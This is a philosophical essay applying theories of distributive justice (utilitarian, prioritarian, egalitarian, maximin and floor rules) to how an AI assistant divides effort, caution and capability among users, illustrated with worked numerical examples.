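# Should AI assistance be distributed on prioritarian, egalitarian or utilitarian lines?

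## What an AI assistant distributes, and among whom

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions, drafts text and carries out tasks for its users. It runs on a large language model, a system that has learned from a very large body of text how to produce fitting replies. A company usually offers the same few models to all its customers, who differ widely in education, wealth, health and fluency in the language they write in, and a few of whom are in a panic when they ask for help. The company is distributing help whether it has the assistant treat them all alike or give some of them longer answers, gentler handling or stronger tools, even if nobody at the company thinks of it that way.

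Philosophers call the study of such divisions distributive justice. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making* (Kuppler, Kern and colleagues, 2021) divides any theory of distributive justice into a principle, which sets the basis on which people receive goods and burdens, and a metric, which sets the kind of good the principle covers. The contemporary theories it reviews all start from the premise that human beings have equal moral worth, but they differ on what equal treatment requires.

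Three principles dominate that debate. Utilitarianism is the view that the best distribution has the largest total of wellbeing, whoever receives it. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit of a given size matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. Egalitarianism is the view that it is in itself bad, or unjust, for some people to be worse off than others. The last two sound alike, and the philosopher Derek Parfit did the most to distinguish them. He wrote in *Equality or Priority?* (1995) that a prioritarian would care just as much about helping a badly off person if nobody better off existed. An egalitarian objects to the inequality between people, so that objection would not apply in this case.

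### Effort, caution and capability

An assistant has three sorts of thing to give.

Effort is the computation, length, care and follow-up that an assistant puts into a request. Suppose a woman wants to contest a parking fine. With little effort, the assistant gives her a template to fill in. With more, it asks for the date on the notice, looks up the grounds for appeal in her city and drafts a letter that fits her case.

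Caution is how readily the assistant warns, holds back, simplifies or refuses to prevent harm. If a father asks how much paracetamol he can give a feverish six-year-old, a very cautious assistant sends him to a pharmacist, while a less cautious one gives the dose for the child's weight and the daily maximum.

Capability is the strength of the model and the tools available to a user. A tenant with a free account might get a small model that cannot open her scanned lease, while a paid account might give her a much stronger one that can read all forty pages.

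Most people want more capability, and up to a point more effort, though a long answer also takes longer to read. Caution is different, because refusing to answer the paracetamol question leaves a nurse worse off but may benefit a tired parent who would misread a decimal point. What matters is therefore how much each person benefits, which we can't work out by counting words, warnings or seconds of computation. Parfit counts in units of benefit in his examples, so someone who rises from 99 to 100 gains exactly as much as someone who rises from 9 to 10. Units of resources are different, since an extra pound usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one. We have to hold the size of the benefit fixed to ask whether it matters more when it goes to the worse off.

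### Scarce help and shared policies

Distributive justice applies most clearly where goods run short. Kuppler and colleagues describe a public agency, such as an employment office with a limited number of training places. Its resource is rivalrous, meaning that what one client gets is no longer available to others, and scarce, meaning that there may be too little to meet every client's needs.

Computing time on a busy day has both features. A processor working on one user's long problem cannot work on another's at the same time, so companies respond with message limits, queues, weaker models at peak hours or higher prices. Each of these is a rule about who gets help, and so is first come, first served, which favours people with time to wait.

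Institutions have long done this kind of rationing. Das (2022), in *Local Justice and the Algorithmic Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources*, takes from the political theorist Jon Elster three criteria that hospitals, shelters and schools use. One is greatest need, which puts the sickest patients at the head of the list for a donated organ. Another is the best final result, which fills elite state schools with already gifted children. The third is the greatest improvement, as in battlefield triage, where doctors treat those whom treatment will help most and pass over both the lightly wounded and the dying. A company with too few hours of its best model could likewise serve the people least able to manage alone, those who would finish with the finest work, or those whose work would improve most. Das thinks none of these criteria is best in every setting. One reason societies often refuse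 simply to maximise results, Das argues, is that patients on an organ list would come to feel that doctors could abandon them.

Much of what an assistant gives, though, is not scarce in the way a kidney is. A plain word is no harder to produce than a technical one. If the servers have spare capacity, a careful answer to one user takes nothing from the next, so it makes sense to give both users a careful answer. Anyone who argues about priority between users should first check whether those users are competing for anything.

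Users' interests often conflict even when no computing time passes from one to another. Developers train a model towards an objective, the standard by which they score its answers, and they usually settle on one policy about risky requests for all users. If a thousand parents ask for a paracetamol dose, and 990 would use the answer correctly while ten would get it wrong, refusing protects the ten but leaves the 990 without an answer. Answering does the reverse, so no single policy is best for every parent. The assistant can reduce the conflict by asking a question first or adding a clear warning to the dose, but some parents will find the question tiresome and some will skip the warning.

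Training objectives also affect how assistance is distributed. If developers score a model by its average rating, a change that slightly pleases many fluent writers can raise the score even if it badly fails a small number of users who struggle with the language. Averaging ratings is therefore a distributive rule. It resembles the utilitarian rule but adds up ratings instead of wellbeing, and the two may differ greatly.

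Das also warns that a series of decisions, each just in its own setting, may together treat one group badly. For example, a company might have decent reasons for limiting its assistant's help with medicine, debt and immigration law, but someone who is ill, in debt and waiting for a visa would be affected by all three limits.

Thinking of assistance as something to distribute has a limit, which matters mostly for caution, because some of what passes between an assistant and a user is not a share of anything. *From Fair Representation to Just Recognition in Generative AI* (2026) sets out the political theorist Iris Marion Young's argument that respect and esteem are ongoing social relations, and that it is a mistake to describe them as goods to be divided. Relational egalitarians, for whom equality means that people stand as equals, take up this point. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's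 *Egalitarianism* (2025) lists infantilisation among the ways of treating someone as an inferior, and notes that spreading such treatment evenly would not make it right. An assistant that talked down to every user would treat them equally in one sense but still offend them all. Other theorists reply that status and self-respect are goods that can be distributed well or badly, like any other. It is probably more plausible to treat distribution and recognition as two dimensions of justice, an approach *From Fair Representation* borrows from the philosopher Nancy Fraser. Effort and capability fall mainly under distribution. Caution falls under both, because a refusal withholds information and may also signal doubt about an adult's competence.

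### What "worse off" can mean

Suppose Claire and Tomas each receive a letter from the tax office about an inheritance. Claire has several million pounds and has never filled in a tax form. Tomas advised clients on tax for twenty years, lost his job, and now lives on very little. Each pastes the letter into an assistant and asks what to do.

Tomas is clearly worse off financially. Claire is worse off at the task, because she needs the whole thing explained, while he wants one threshold confirmed. Either could be worse off in wellbeing, since Tomas may be cheerful by nature and Claire may be grieving for the parent who left her the money. An assistant can't follow an instruction to favour the worse off here until someone specifies which measure to use.

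Advantage, meaning how well off a person is, can be measured in three main ways. Resources are the easiest to observe. They include income and wealth, and the philosopher John Rawls широens them to "primary goods", the all-purpose means to almost any plan of life, including rights, opportunities and the social bases of self-respect. Wellbeing is closer to what people ultimately care about, but it is an unreliable guide to what they are owed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who grew up with little may learn to be content with it, while those with a privileged upbringing may need much more to be equally content. A rule that equalised contentment would then send resources to the privileged group.

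Opportunity, what a person is in a position to do and to be, is the third. The economist Amartya Sen brought it to the centre of the debate with one awkward case. Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, describes a disabled man with a jolly disposition. He is as happy as anyone, so a measure of wellbeing finds nothing amiss. He has the income and rights that others have, so a measure of primary goods finds nothing either. Helping him is expensive and adds little to his happiness, so a utilitarian would spend the money elsewhere. Yet he cannot move about, and most of us think that this gives him a claim. Sen concludes that the other measures leave out "basic capabilities", such as being able to get around or to take part in the life of the community. (These belong to persons, and have no connection with the capability of a model.)

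In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (1989), the philosopher G. A. Cohen accepts half of this. He uses Tiny Tim, the happy, lame boy in Dickens, to show that a person can need a wheelchair without lacking wellbeing. He also describes a man who can move his arms unusually well but suffers severe pain afterwards. This man lacks no ability in the ordinary sense, yet egalitarians would still want to buy him the painkiller. Cohen therefore proposes "equal access to advantage", where advantage includes both resources and wellbeing, and a person has a claim only for disadvantages that do not reflect his own choices. He admits that he cannot say systematically what counts as an advantage.

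Nobody has settled the matter since. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the objections each side raises. Defenders of Sen's approach accuse Rawls of making a fetish of goods, when what matters is what people can do with them. Defenders of wellbeing make the same charge against Sen's followers, arguing that people want a good life and that a long list of options is only a means to one. For an assistant, the strongest point is Sen's observation that people differ in how much they can do with the same goods. Eight hundred words on inheritance tax may leave Tomas better equipped and Claire more confused, so an assistant can put equal effort into both without helping them equally.

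Who counts as worse off also depends on the period considered. Parfit separates people who are worse off over their lives as a whole, people who are worse off at the moment, and people with the more urgent need. He imagines a choice between treating a painful illness that occasionally strikes the rich and subsidising seaside holidays for the poor, where the treatment works so poorly that everyone involved would rather have the holiday. Someone who still chooses the treatment is giving priority to the more urgent need, not to the worse off. The usual version of prioritarianism, according to PhilPapers' *Priority and Prioritarianism*, looks at whole lives. On that version, Claire's ignorance of tax forms is barely a disadvantage. It may still matter, because a beginner might gain more from a good explanation than an expert would. A utilitarian could favour Claire for that reason alone, but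 a prioritarian would have to weigh her larger gain against Tomas's worse position.

A distribution rule must also specify whether it compares individuals or groups. Suppose that Claire speaks a dialect whose speakers are poor on average. A rule that favours the group favours her, and a rule that looks at individuals does not. *Social groups and normative individualism* accepts that individual persons are the ultimate source of moral value, but doubts that this alone settles what should count when we judge a society. Comparing groups also has a practical advantage, because a developer can compare error rates between dialects without knowing each speaker's circumstances. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) defines maximin, the rule that picks the distribution in which the worst off do best, in terms of the worst-off group. However, a group average can hide the situation of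 individuals like Claire or Tomas.

The comparison also requires deciding whom to include. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses whether duties of equality hold only within particular states or across the world, a question with practical consequences for an assistant used in many countries. A teacher in Lagos may be comfortable by local standards and poor by those of London. People who cannot use the assistant because they lack an internet connection or a common language may be worse off still, and a principle that applies only among users would exclude them.

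### Five choices

Turning "be fair to disadvantaged users" into a policy therefore requires five choices, the first of which is how to measure advantage.

The rule for distributing something is a separate choice from what is distributed. Sen notes that one could equalise people's basic capabilities, put the worst off first, or add up the gains as a utilitarian adds up wellbeing. Other rules besides the three main principles include maximin and the floor principle, which maximises the total or average once everyone has a guaranteed minimum.

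The rule also needs a source of authority, a reason why people who lose by it should accept it. That authority might rest on philosophical argument, a company's right to run its own product, a vote, or what people would choose if they did not know their own position. Good intentions are a weak basis. Das recalls that the Seattle committee that decided who would get dialysis in the 1960s relied heavily on its members' own ideas of social worth, in which economic status ranked high.

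Another choice is which information about disadvantage the assistant uses. It can act on stated disadvantage, which the user, a profile or stored memory supplies, or on inferred disadvantage, which the model guesses from cues such as spelling, dialect or topic. Kuppler and colleagues insist on separating the prediction from the decision, since either the guess or the rule for acting on it can be wrong while the other is sound. Both kinds of information have drawbacks. People may misstate their circumstances to get better treatment, as Das reports of homelessness services in Los Angeles. Finding out how well off people are can also be intrusive, which Cohen illustrates with an official who comes to the door, says "Hi! I'm from the Ministry of Equality," and asks whether the resident is unusually happy today.

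The last choice is whether to apply the rule in a single conversation, in the model's training, in the price of access, or in public policy. This choice limits the others. For example, a tax authority has Tomas's income on file, while the assistant has only a pasted letter and one question.

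## The principles as rules for dividing help

Economists' standard way to turn a principle of distribution into a formula is called a social welfare function. Adler and Norheim (2022), in *Prioritarianism in Practice*, explain how it works for government policy. An analyst describes each possible outcome as a list of numbers showing how well off each person would be. A rule then ranks the lists. The economist Abram Bergson introduced the idea in 1938, and it has been common in work on income tax and the measurement of inequality since about 1970. A company could use the same method to divide an assistant's effort if someone could supply the numbers.

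The rule depends only on people's wellbeing, so it makes no difference whether the assistant spoke to Ana with respect or Ben brought his troubles on himself, unless that changes somebody's wellbeing. Nebel argues in *Utils and Shmutils* (2021) that the method should still interest people who object to this, because wellbeing matters even if other things do too.

### Ana, Ben and four units of effort

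Suppose that Ana and Ben each ask an assistant for help with a job application. Ana's wellbeing stands at 4 and Ben's at 16. The assistant has four units of effort to spend, which it can split as finely as it likes. Each unit would raise Ana's wellbeing by 2 or Ben's by 3, perhaps because Ben knows better what to do with a detailed answer. (Real replies rarely change a life this much. The example exaggerates to keep the arithmetic simple.)

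If Ana gets *a* units, she ends at 4 + 2a. Ben gets the other 4 − a units and ends at 16 + 3(4 − a), which is 28 − 3a.

| Units to Ana | Ana | Ben | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 28 | 32 | 24 |
| 1 | 6 | 25 | 31 | 19 |
| 2 | 8 | 22 | 30 | 14 |
| 3 | 10 | 19 | 29 | 9 |
| 4 | 12 | 16 | 28 | 4 |

Every unit that moves from Ben to Ana takes 3 from him and gives her 2, so the total falls by 1 and the gap narrows by 5.

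The utilitarian function is a plain sum, W = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ, where each w is one person's wellbeing. The total is largest in the top row, so a utilitarian gives all four units to Ben, and the result is (4, 28), with Ana's level first. The choice depends only on who gains more from each unit. If each unit were worth 4 to Ana and 3 to Ben, the utilitarian would give her all four, even though she would finish ahead of him at (20, 16).

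When Kuppler and colleagues write the principles as allocation rules, they assume for simplicity that a given amount of a resource is equally valuable to everybody. On that assumption, a utilitarian has no preference among the possible divisions here, because if a unit were worth 2 to either person, every division would give a total value of 28.

A prioritarian also adds up wellbeing, but first applies a function g to each person's level, so that W = g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) requires g to be strictly increasing and strictly concave, so extra wellbeing always counts for something, but for less the more a person already has. If g is the square root, for example, raising someone's wellbeing from 4 to 5 adds about 0.24 to W, while raising it from 16 to 17 adds about 0.12.

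Adding the square roots in each row of the table gives, from top to bottom, 7.29, 7.45, 7.519, 7.521 and 7.46. The best division therefore gives Ana between two and three units. At that division, a little more effort would add the same amount to the total whether it went to Ana or Ben. The slope of the square root at w is 1/(2√w), so 2/√(Ana's level) must equal 3/√(Ben's level), which means Ben is 2.25 times as well off as Ana. Setting 28 − 3a equal to 2.25 × (4 + 2a) gives a ≈ 2.53, which leaves Ana at about 9.1 and Ben at 20.4.

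There are infinitely many concave functions, so prioritarianism is a family of rules and someone has to choose among them. Many economists use the Atkinson form, after Anthony Atkinson:

g(w) = w^(1 − γ) / (1 − γ)

The parameter γ (gamma) sets how much extra weight the worse off get. When γ is 0, the formula is the utilitarian sum. When γ is ½, it is twice the square root, which ranks outcomes the same way as the square root. When γ is 1, the formula is undefined, so the logarithm is used instead. As γ grows, the rule approaches absolute priority for the worst off.

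For Ana and Ben, fairly modest values of γ produce the whole range of answers. Ana gets nothing when γ is below about 0.21 and all of the effort when it is above about 1.41. At γ = 1, she gets most of the effort, and the result is about (11.3, 17).

### Where the next unit goes

An assistant that gets requests all day often has to choose which of two people to help with a little spare effort, and rarely plans a whole budget at once. Under the prioritarian formula, it multiplies each person's gain by their priority weight and helps whoever has the larger product.

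With the Atkinson form, the slope of g at wellbeing w is 1/w^γ. If we set Ben's weight at 1, Ana's is (16/4)^γ, or 4^γ. She should get the next bit of effort if

2 × 4^γ > 3 × 1

This holds when 4^γ is more than 1.5, which means γ must be more than log 1.5 / log 4, or about 0.29. With the square root, Ana's weight is 2, so her side of the comparison comes to 4 and Ben's to 3.

This rule is exact only for a small amount of effort, because Ana's weight falls as she becomes better off. If the assistant must give a whole unit to one person, taking Ana from 4 to 6 or Ben from 16 to 19, γ has to exceed about 0.32 for Ana to get it.

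Applying the rule slice by slice gives the same division as planning the whole budget at once. With the square root, the first 1.56 units go to Ana and take her to about 7.1. At that point Ben is 2.25 times as well off as she is, her weight has dropped to 1.5, and the two products are equal. The assistant then divides the rest to keep them equal, giving Ana about 0.98 of a unit and Ben about 1.47.

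Being worse off doesn't guarantee help under this rule. If a unit were worth only 1 to Ana, the square-root function would give her 1 × 2 = 2 against Ben's 3, and Ben would get the next unit. A prioritarian assistant therefore has to estimate both how badly off someone is and how much its help would benefit them. A utilitarian assistant needs only the second estimate, since it gives everyone a weight of 1.

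The example also shows that accepting priority for the worse off in general commits someone to little. Prioritarians differ from utilitarians in accepting the Pigou-Dalton principle, under which moving wellbeing from a better-off person to a worse-off one counts as an improvement if the gap shrinks and nobody else is affected. Adler (2013) points out in *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice* that the principle covers only "non-leaky" transfers, in which one person gains exactly what the other loses. Moving a unit of effort from Ben to Ana is leaky, because he loses 3 and she gains 2. A prioritarian with a γ of 0.1 would accept the principle and still give all four units to Ben.

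### Subtracting a penalty for gaps

An egalitarian can start from the total and take something off for inequality. The simplest version for two people is

W = total − k × gap

where k is the amount of total wellbeing that we would give up to narrow the gap by 1. Moving a unit of effort to Ana lowers the total by 1 and the gap by 5, so it changes W by 5k − 1. That is positive when k is more than 0.2, whichever unit we are considering. Below 0.2 Ben gets everything, above it Ana does, and at exactly 0.2 every row of the table scores 27.2.

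The square-root rule stopped partway, but this one jumps from one end to the other because, while Ben is ahead, the formula equals (1 + k) × Ana's level + (1 − k) × Ben's level. These weights depend on who is ahead but not on how far ahead, so they stay the same as Ana catches up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes rules with fixed weights for each rank as generalised Gini rules, after a common measure of income inequality. These rules need positive weights, so k must be below 1. With k above 1, an assistant would waste effort rather than give it to Ben, even if Ana had no use for it.

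A third user makes it easier to see why an egalitarian rule differs in kind from a prioritarian one. Suppose Cara also uses the assistant, nothing we do for Ana or Ben affects her, and the egalitarian rule subtracts 0.15 times the sum of the gaps between every pair of people.

If Cara is at 10, giving one unit to Ana puts Ana, Ben and Cara at 6, 16 and 10. The total is 32, the gaps add up to 20, and the score is 29. Giving the unit to Ben puts them at 4, 19 and 10, with a score of 28.5, so Ana gets it. If Cara is at 40 instead, helping Ana scores 51.8 and helping Ben scores 52.2, so the unit goes to Ben, even though nothing about Ana or Ben has changed.

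Under a prioritarian rule Cara's level could not matter, because it adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison. Philosophers and economists call this property separability. Adler and Norheim note that it makes a rule much easier to use, since analysts can ignore everyone the decision doesn't affect. A company that penalised gaps would need to know how all its other users were doing before it could decide between any two users.

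Even so, an egalitarian and a prioritarian may rank every outcome identically. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any prioritarian ranking can also be written as a total minus a measure of inequality, if we pick the right measure. Atkinson's work suggests how to build one. For (4, 28), the sum of square roots would be the same if both people had about 13.3. That equal distribution totals about 26.6, while the real total is 32, so the measure of inequality is the difference, about 5.4. For (12, 16), the equal level is about 13.9 each, and the measure is only about 0.1. Subtracting these measures from the totals gives the same ranking as the square-root rule, so two designers could build the same assistant and disagree about why it is fair.

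### Helping the worst off, or guaranteeing a floor

Under maximin, only the lowest number in each list counts. Ana has the lowest number in every row of the table, so she gets all four units and the result is (12, 16). Two more units would also go to her and bring her level with Ben at 16. After that, Ana would get three units for every two that went to Ben, which would keep them level.

Maximin would still give the unit to Ana no matter how much Ben would gain from it, even if it were worth 0.1 to her and 300 to him.

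Maximin also ignores some gains that make nobody worse off. It ranks (12, 16) and (12, 19) as equally good because the lowest number is the same, even though Ben is better off in the second and Ana is no worse off. Leximin avoids this problem by comparing the worst off first, then the second worst off if the worst off are tied, and so on. John Rawls, whose work made maximin famous, endorsed this version.

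Ties are a problem in practice. Diaz (2024), in *Pessimistic Evaluation*, studied how researchers compare search engines and recommendation systems, usually by averaging scores over all queries. Judging each system by its worst result instead left 83 percent of the entries in one 2021 search competition tied, because most systems fail completely on some query. Leximin could separate them, but it moved some entries a long way, including one that fell from sixth by average score to 36th. Anyone grading assistants by their worst-served user would probably have the same problem with ties, since every assistant will have given some user a useless answer.

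If the floor is 8, the floor principle gives Ana the two units she needs to reach it. The other two go to Ben, who benefits more from them, and the result is (8, 22).

The result depends almost entirely on where the floor is set. If the floor is 4 or lower, Ana already meets it and Ben gets all the effort, as under utilitarianism. A floor of 10 gives (10, 19), and a floor of 12 gives the same result as maximin. A company that promises "a decent minimum for every user" therefore tells users very little about how it will divide its effort unless it names the level.

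Ana can't reach a floor of 15, because the most she can get is 12. Read strictly, the principle then doesn't determine how to divide the help. The closest formula in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a version of sufficientism, avoids this by giving each outcome two scores. The main score is the sum of a concave function of each person's wellbeing, counting wellbeing only up to the floor. The second score, the plain sum of wellbeing above the floor, is used only to break ties. With a floor of 8 this again gives (8, 22), and with a floor of 15 it gives Ana everything.

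Another variant also keeps some priority for the worse off above the floor. If we use the square root both above and below a floor of 8, the result is again about (9.1, 20.4), because the square-root rule alone takes Ana past 8.

Under leximin and the floor rules, but not the Atkinson form, a tiny gain to one person can outweigh any gain, however large, to others. Economists rule this out with an axiom called continuity. Suppose we rank outcomes only by people's wellbeing, treat people impartially and count a gain to one person as an improvement if nobody loses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that only prioritarian rules then satisfy continuity, separability and the Pigou-Dalton principle together. This doesn't prove prioritarianism right, because egalitarians reject separability.

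### Priority weights and the value of money

Utilitarians also tend to favour giving money to the poor, because an extra pound usually benefits a poor person more than a rich one. This reason is easily mistaken for a prioritarian one. Adler and Norheim distinguish the diminishing value of resources, which utilitarians accept, from the diminishing moral importance of wellbeing itself, which only prioritarians accept.

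Suppose that people's wellbeing is the square root of their annual income in thousands of pounds. Ana's wellbeing of 4 then corresponds to an income of £16,000, and Ben's 16 to £256,000. An extra £1,000 would raise Ana's wellbeing by about 0.12 and Ben's by about 0.03. A utilitarian would give it to Ana, because it does her about four times as much good. A prioritarian who values wellbeing by its square root would also give each unit of her gain about twice the weight of Ben's, so the money would count for about eight times as much if it went to her.

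The two effects can take the same mathematical form. The utilitarian in this example adds up the square roots of people's incomes, as the Atkinson form with a γ of ½ would if applied to incomes. Atkinson's 1970 paper did apply the formula to incomes, and later writers applied it to wellbeing. A developer who takes a value of γ from a study of income inequality may therefore be using a number that reflects the diminishing value of money as well as any priority for the worse off.

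The gains of 2 and 3 in the main example are measured in units of wellbeing, so they should already include any tendency for help to do more for people who have less. The priority weight is therefore applied in addition to that effect.

### What each rule needs to know about people

All these rules assume that we can compare one person's wellbeing with another's. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule based only on how each person ranks them can satisfy a few modest conditions, such as respecting unanimous preferences and having no dictator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the result to the lack of comparisons between people. A developer who knows only that Ana and Ben would each like the four units also lacks a way to compare their wellbeing.

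The rules require different comparisons of well-being. According to Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, utilitarianism requires comparing gains and losses, maximin requires comparing levels, and the Atkinson form requires comparing ratios.

A utilitarian has to know that Ben's gain of 3 is larger than Ana's gain of 2, but doesn't need to know which of them is worse off. Adding 100 to all of Ben's numbers wouldn't change the utilitarian's choice. But if we measured Ben's wellbeing in units twice as large, his gain would shrink to 1.5 and all the effort would go to Ana.

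Maximin, by contrast, requires us to know that Ana is worse off than Ben and that the effort would help her at all, but not how her gain compares with his. If we replace every number in the table by its square, she is still worse off in every row and still gets everything. In practice, it may be easier to find out who is worse off and whether the effort would help them than to compare gains.

The gap penalty and the floor principle need both kinds of comparison. To apply a floor, for example, we must know who is below it, and then who gains most from the remaining effort.

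Knowing both levels and gains is not enough for every rule. In 1978 the economists Deschamps and Gevers proved that, with this information, a separable rule that meets a few other standard conditions must be either leximin or essentially utilitarian. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, likewise finds that rules using this information have to ignore a range of distributional concerns. A compromise between leximin and utilitarianism therefore requires either dropping one of the conditions or having more information. The gap penalty drops separability, while the Atkinson form keeps it but requires a scale with a meaningful zero, so that it makes sense to call Ben four times as well off as Ana.

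We can see why by adding 20 to everyone's numbers, much as we add 273 to convert Celsius to kelvins. Nobody's life has changed, but Ana is now at 24 and Ben at 36. Under the square-root function, Ana's priority weight falls from 2 to √(36/24), about 1.22. Her gain of 2 now counts as 2.45, less than Ben's 3, so he gets the first slice. He also gets every later slice, which takes him to 48, where Ana's weight is still only 1.41. On the old scale, the final result is (4, 28), the utilitarian answer.

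So the choice of zero can matter as much as the choice of γ, though it gets far less attention. A common proposal sets zero at a neutral life, one that is neither worth living nor worth not living. In *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, Adler and Treich (2015) count the choice of such a scale among the ethical decisions prioritarians have to make, so we can't leave it to whoever designs the survey.

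If zero represents a neutral life, the square-root rule gives no answer for anyone whose life is worse than neutral, because negative numbers have no real square root. Other values of γ give perverse answers, such as recommending that we make the most miserable people worse off. Putting zero at the lowest level that anyone could reach in the choice at hand avoids negative numbers, but Nebel shows that it lets an option nobody would choose reverse the decision. If we can help two equally miserable people by 1 each or help one of them by 3, the rule compares (1, 1) with (0, 3) and prefers to help both. Adding a third option that would make both people worse off by 100 moves zero down, so the rule compares (101, 101) with (100, 103) and prefers to help only one of them.

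Some economists use an exponential function instead, g(w) = −e^(−λw), known as the Kolm-Pollak form. It works with negative numbers, and the position of zero makes no difference, because Ana's priority weight depends only on how far she is below Ben. But the result can depend on the size of the units. With a gap of 12, Ana's weight is e^(12λ). If λ is 0.02, that is 1.27, below the 1.5 she needs, so Ben gets the first slice. If we double all the numbers, as when we switch from pounds sterling to fifty-pence pieces, the gap becomes 24, her weight rises to 1.62, and she gets the slice instead. For this reason Matthew Adler, the legal scholar behind much of this work, prefers the Atkinson form, the only kind of prioritarian rule that doubling never affects.

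Nebel replies that λ is an amount per unit of wellbeing, as a speed is a distance per hour. When the numbers double, λ should therefore halve, and then Ben gets the first slice on either scale. This seems right, and it also explains when a floor should change. A floor of 8 has to become 16 if we only double the numbers, but it stays at 8 if Ana and Ben really become twice as well off, in which case Ana reaches it without any help. The drawback of Nebel's solution is that somebody has to justify the value of λ in terms of actual lives.

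A scale can also be nonlinear, which is harder to detect. Suppose a company measures wellbeing with a questionnaire whose scores are the square roots of the true levels, so that Ana scores 2 and Ben 4. Even if everyone applies their own formula correctly, a utilitarian who adds up the scores will divide the effort as the square-root prioritarian did, leaving Ana at a true level of about 9.1 and Ben at 20.4. A prioritarian who takes the square root of the scores will in effect give Ana priority twice, leaving her at about 10.6 and Ben at 18.1.

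To know which of them gives priority to the worse off, we need a measure of wellbeing that doesn't already have the priority built in. In *Antiprioritarianism*, Greaves (2015) uses the term "content problem" for the difficulty of saying exactly what prioritarians claim. Many prioritarians have responded by using numbers that economists derive from people's preferences between gambles. Greaves argues that this produces an entirely different theory from one that starts with amounts of wellbeing. A company that has only satisfaction scores from 1 to 10 faces a more basic version of the problem. It doesn't know whether going from 2 to 3 is as large an improvement as going from 8 to 9, so it can't tell how much priority a given value of γ would give to Ana.

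## The arguments between the principles

Two developers can agree on every number about Ana and Ben and still divide the four units of effort differently, because they disagree about whether a person's position should affect how much her gains count, and if so why. Philosophers and economists have spent decades testing the possible answers on difficult cases, many of them about sick children, and have found that every principle implies something hard to accept.

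### Why add up wellbeing?

The oldest argument for utilitarianism is impartiality. An hour less of worry is as good for Ana as for Ben. In *Another Defence of the Priority View*, Parfit (2012) quotes Thomas Nagel, who is not a utilitarian, as writing that "everyone counts the same". Parfit remarks that a utilitarian could add that it makes no difference how well off anyone is, a claim he finds plausible but false. That claim doesn't follow from impartiality, because a prioritarian who counts Ana's gains double when she is at 4 would do the same for Ben if he were at 4.

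Utilitarians therefore need a separate reason for adding up wellbeing with equal weights, and for a long time they gave little justification. Jeremy Bentham told his readers to add up the good and bad effects of an act on each person and take the balance. In *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, Greaves finds no attempt by Bentham to justify this summing.

The economist John Harsanyi supplied the missing argument. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, looks at gambles rather than certain outcomes. His aggregation theorem, in the form that philosophers now use, has three premises:

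1. The ranking of gambles from better to worse overall obeys expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk. We can then give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the better of two gambles is always the one with the higher average utility, weighted by probability.
2. The ranking of gambles from better to worse for each person obeys the same theory.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for somebody, it is better overall.

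The conclusion is that the overall value of an outcome equals the sum of everybody's utilities, on suitably chosen scales.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the main step by dividing fruit between two people, and it works just as well with help. Suppose a coin toss decides who gets a good answer. Under one arrangement, Ana and Ben both get one if the coin lands heads, and neither does if it lands tails. Under another, Ana alone gets one on heads and Ben alone on tails. Each of them has an even chance either way, so the arrangements are equally good for both, and by the third premise they are equally good overall. By the first premise, a gamble is worth the average of its outcomes. Writing V for overall value, we get

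½ V(both) + ½ V(neither) = ½ V(Ana only) + ½ V(Ben only)

If we set the value of helping neither at zero, the value of helping both is the value of helping Ana plus the value of helping Ben.

An egalitarian will reject the third premise because she denies that the two arrangements are equally good. The first leaves Ana and Ben with the same help however the coin lands, while the second is certain to leave one of them with more. A prioritarian can accept the equation, since her rule is also a sum, but she disagrees about which quantities should be added.

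Sen and the economist John Weymark attacked the argument at this point. Harsanyi's utilities are numbers that we read off a ranking of gambles, and nothing in the premises ties them to amounts of wellbeing. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an example in which utility is the square root of wellbeing. If two people have 5 units of wellbeing each, their utilities add up to about 4.5. If one has 10 and the other nothing, the sum is about 3.2. Total wellbeing is the same in both cases, but the sum of utilities is higher for the equal split, which a prioritarian would also prefer. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016) summarise Sen's view as being that neither this theorem nor Harsanyi's other one, about an impartial observer, is really about utilitarianism. *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (Weymark 2005) traces the criticism to the claim that utility theory only ranks options, whereas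 a utilitarian needs to know how large the differences in wellbeing are.

One way to close the gap is to add that one gamble is better for a person than another exactly when it has more expected wellbeing, which is the average over its possible results, weighted by their probability. But then playing double-or-quits with all the good in your life would be no worse for you than keeping what you have, which is hard to believe. Greaves instead defends Harsanyi by arguing that nobody had settled what an amount of wellbeing was before decision theory, so he was free to use utilities as the measure and had not confused them with anything else. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the idea with boxes in a warehouse, where "twice the size" could refer to the length of a side, the area of a face or the volume.

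Greaves shows that Harsanyi made no mistake, but that doesn't settle whether to help Ana or Ben. If we may choose the measure, a prioritarian can choose a different one and describe the same ranking as prioritarian. Still, anyone who accepts the premises and thinks it makes no difference who occupies which position must be as averse to inequality between people as they think one should be to risk within a single life. So if you would rather have an adequate answer for certain than an even chance of a brilliant or a useless one, you should also prefer an assistant that serves two people adequately to one that serves one brilliantly and fails the other.

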